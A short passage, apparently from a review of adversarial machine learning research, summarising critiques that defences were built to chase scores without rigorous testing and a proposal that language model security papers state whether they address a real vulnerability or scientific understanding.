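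Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame the way researchers worked more than the problem itself. They say researchers focused on improving target scores and neglected rigorous, standardised testing. This led to many improvised defences, most of which later testing showed to be flawed. They fear that research on language models will repeat the pattern, with worse consequences.

Rando and colleagues propose that each paper state whether it studies a real vulnerability or aims at scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. A paper about a real vulnerability can be valuable even if the harm is hard to measure, as long as the danger is clear. A paper that aims at understanding should choose a problem precise enough to show whether a method works, even if no real attacker would have to follow its rules.
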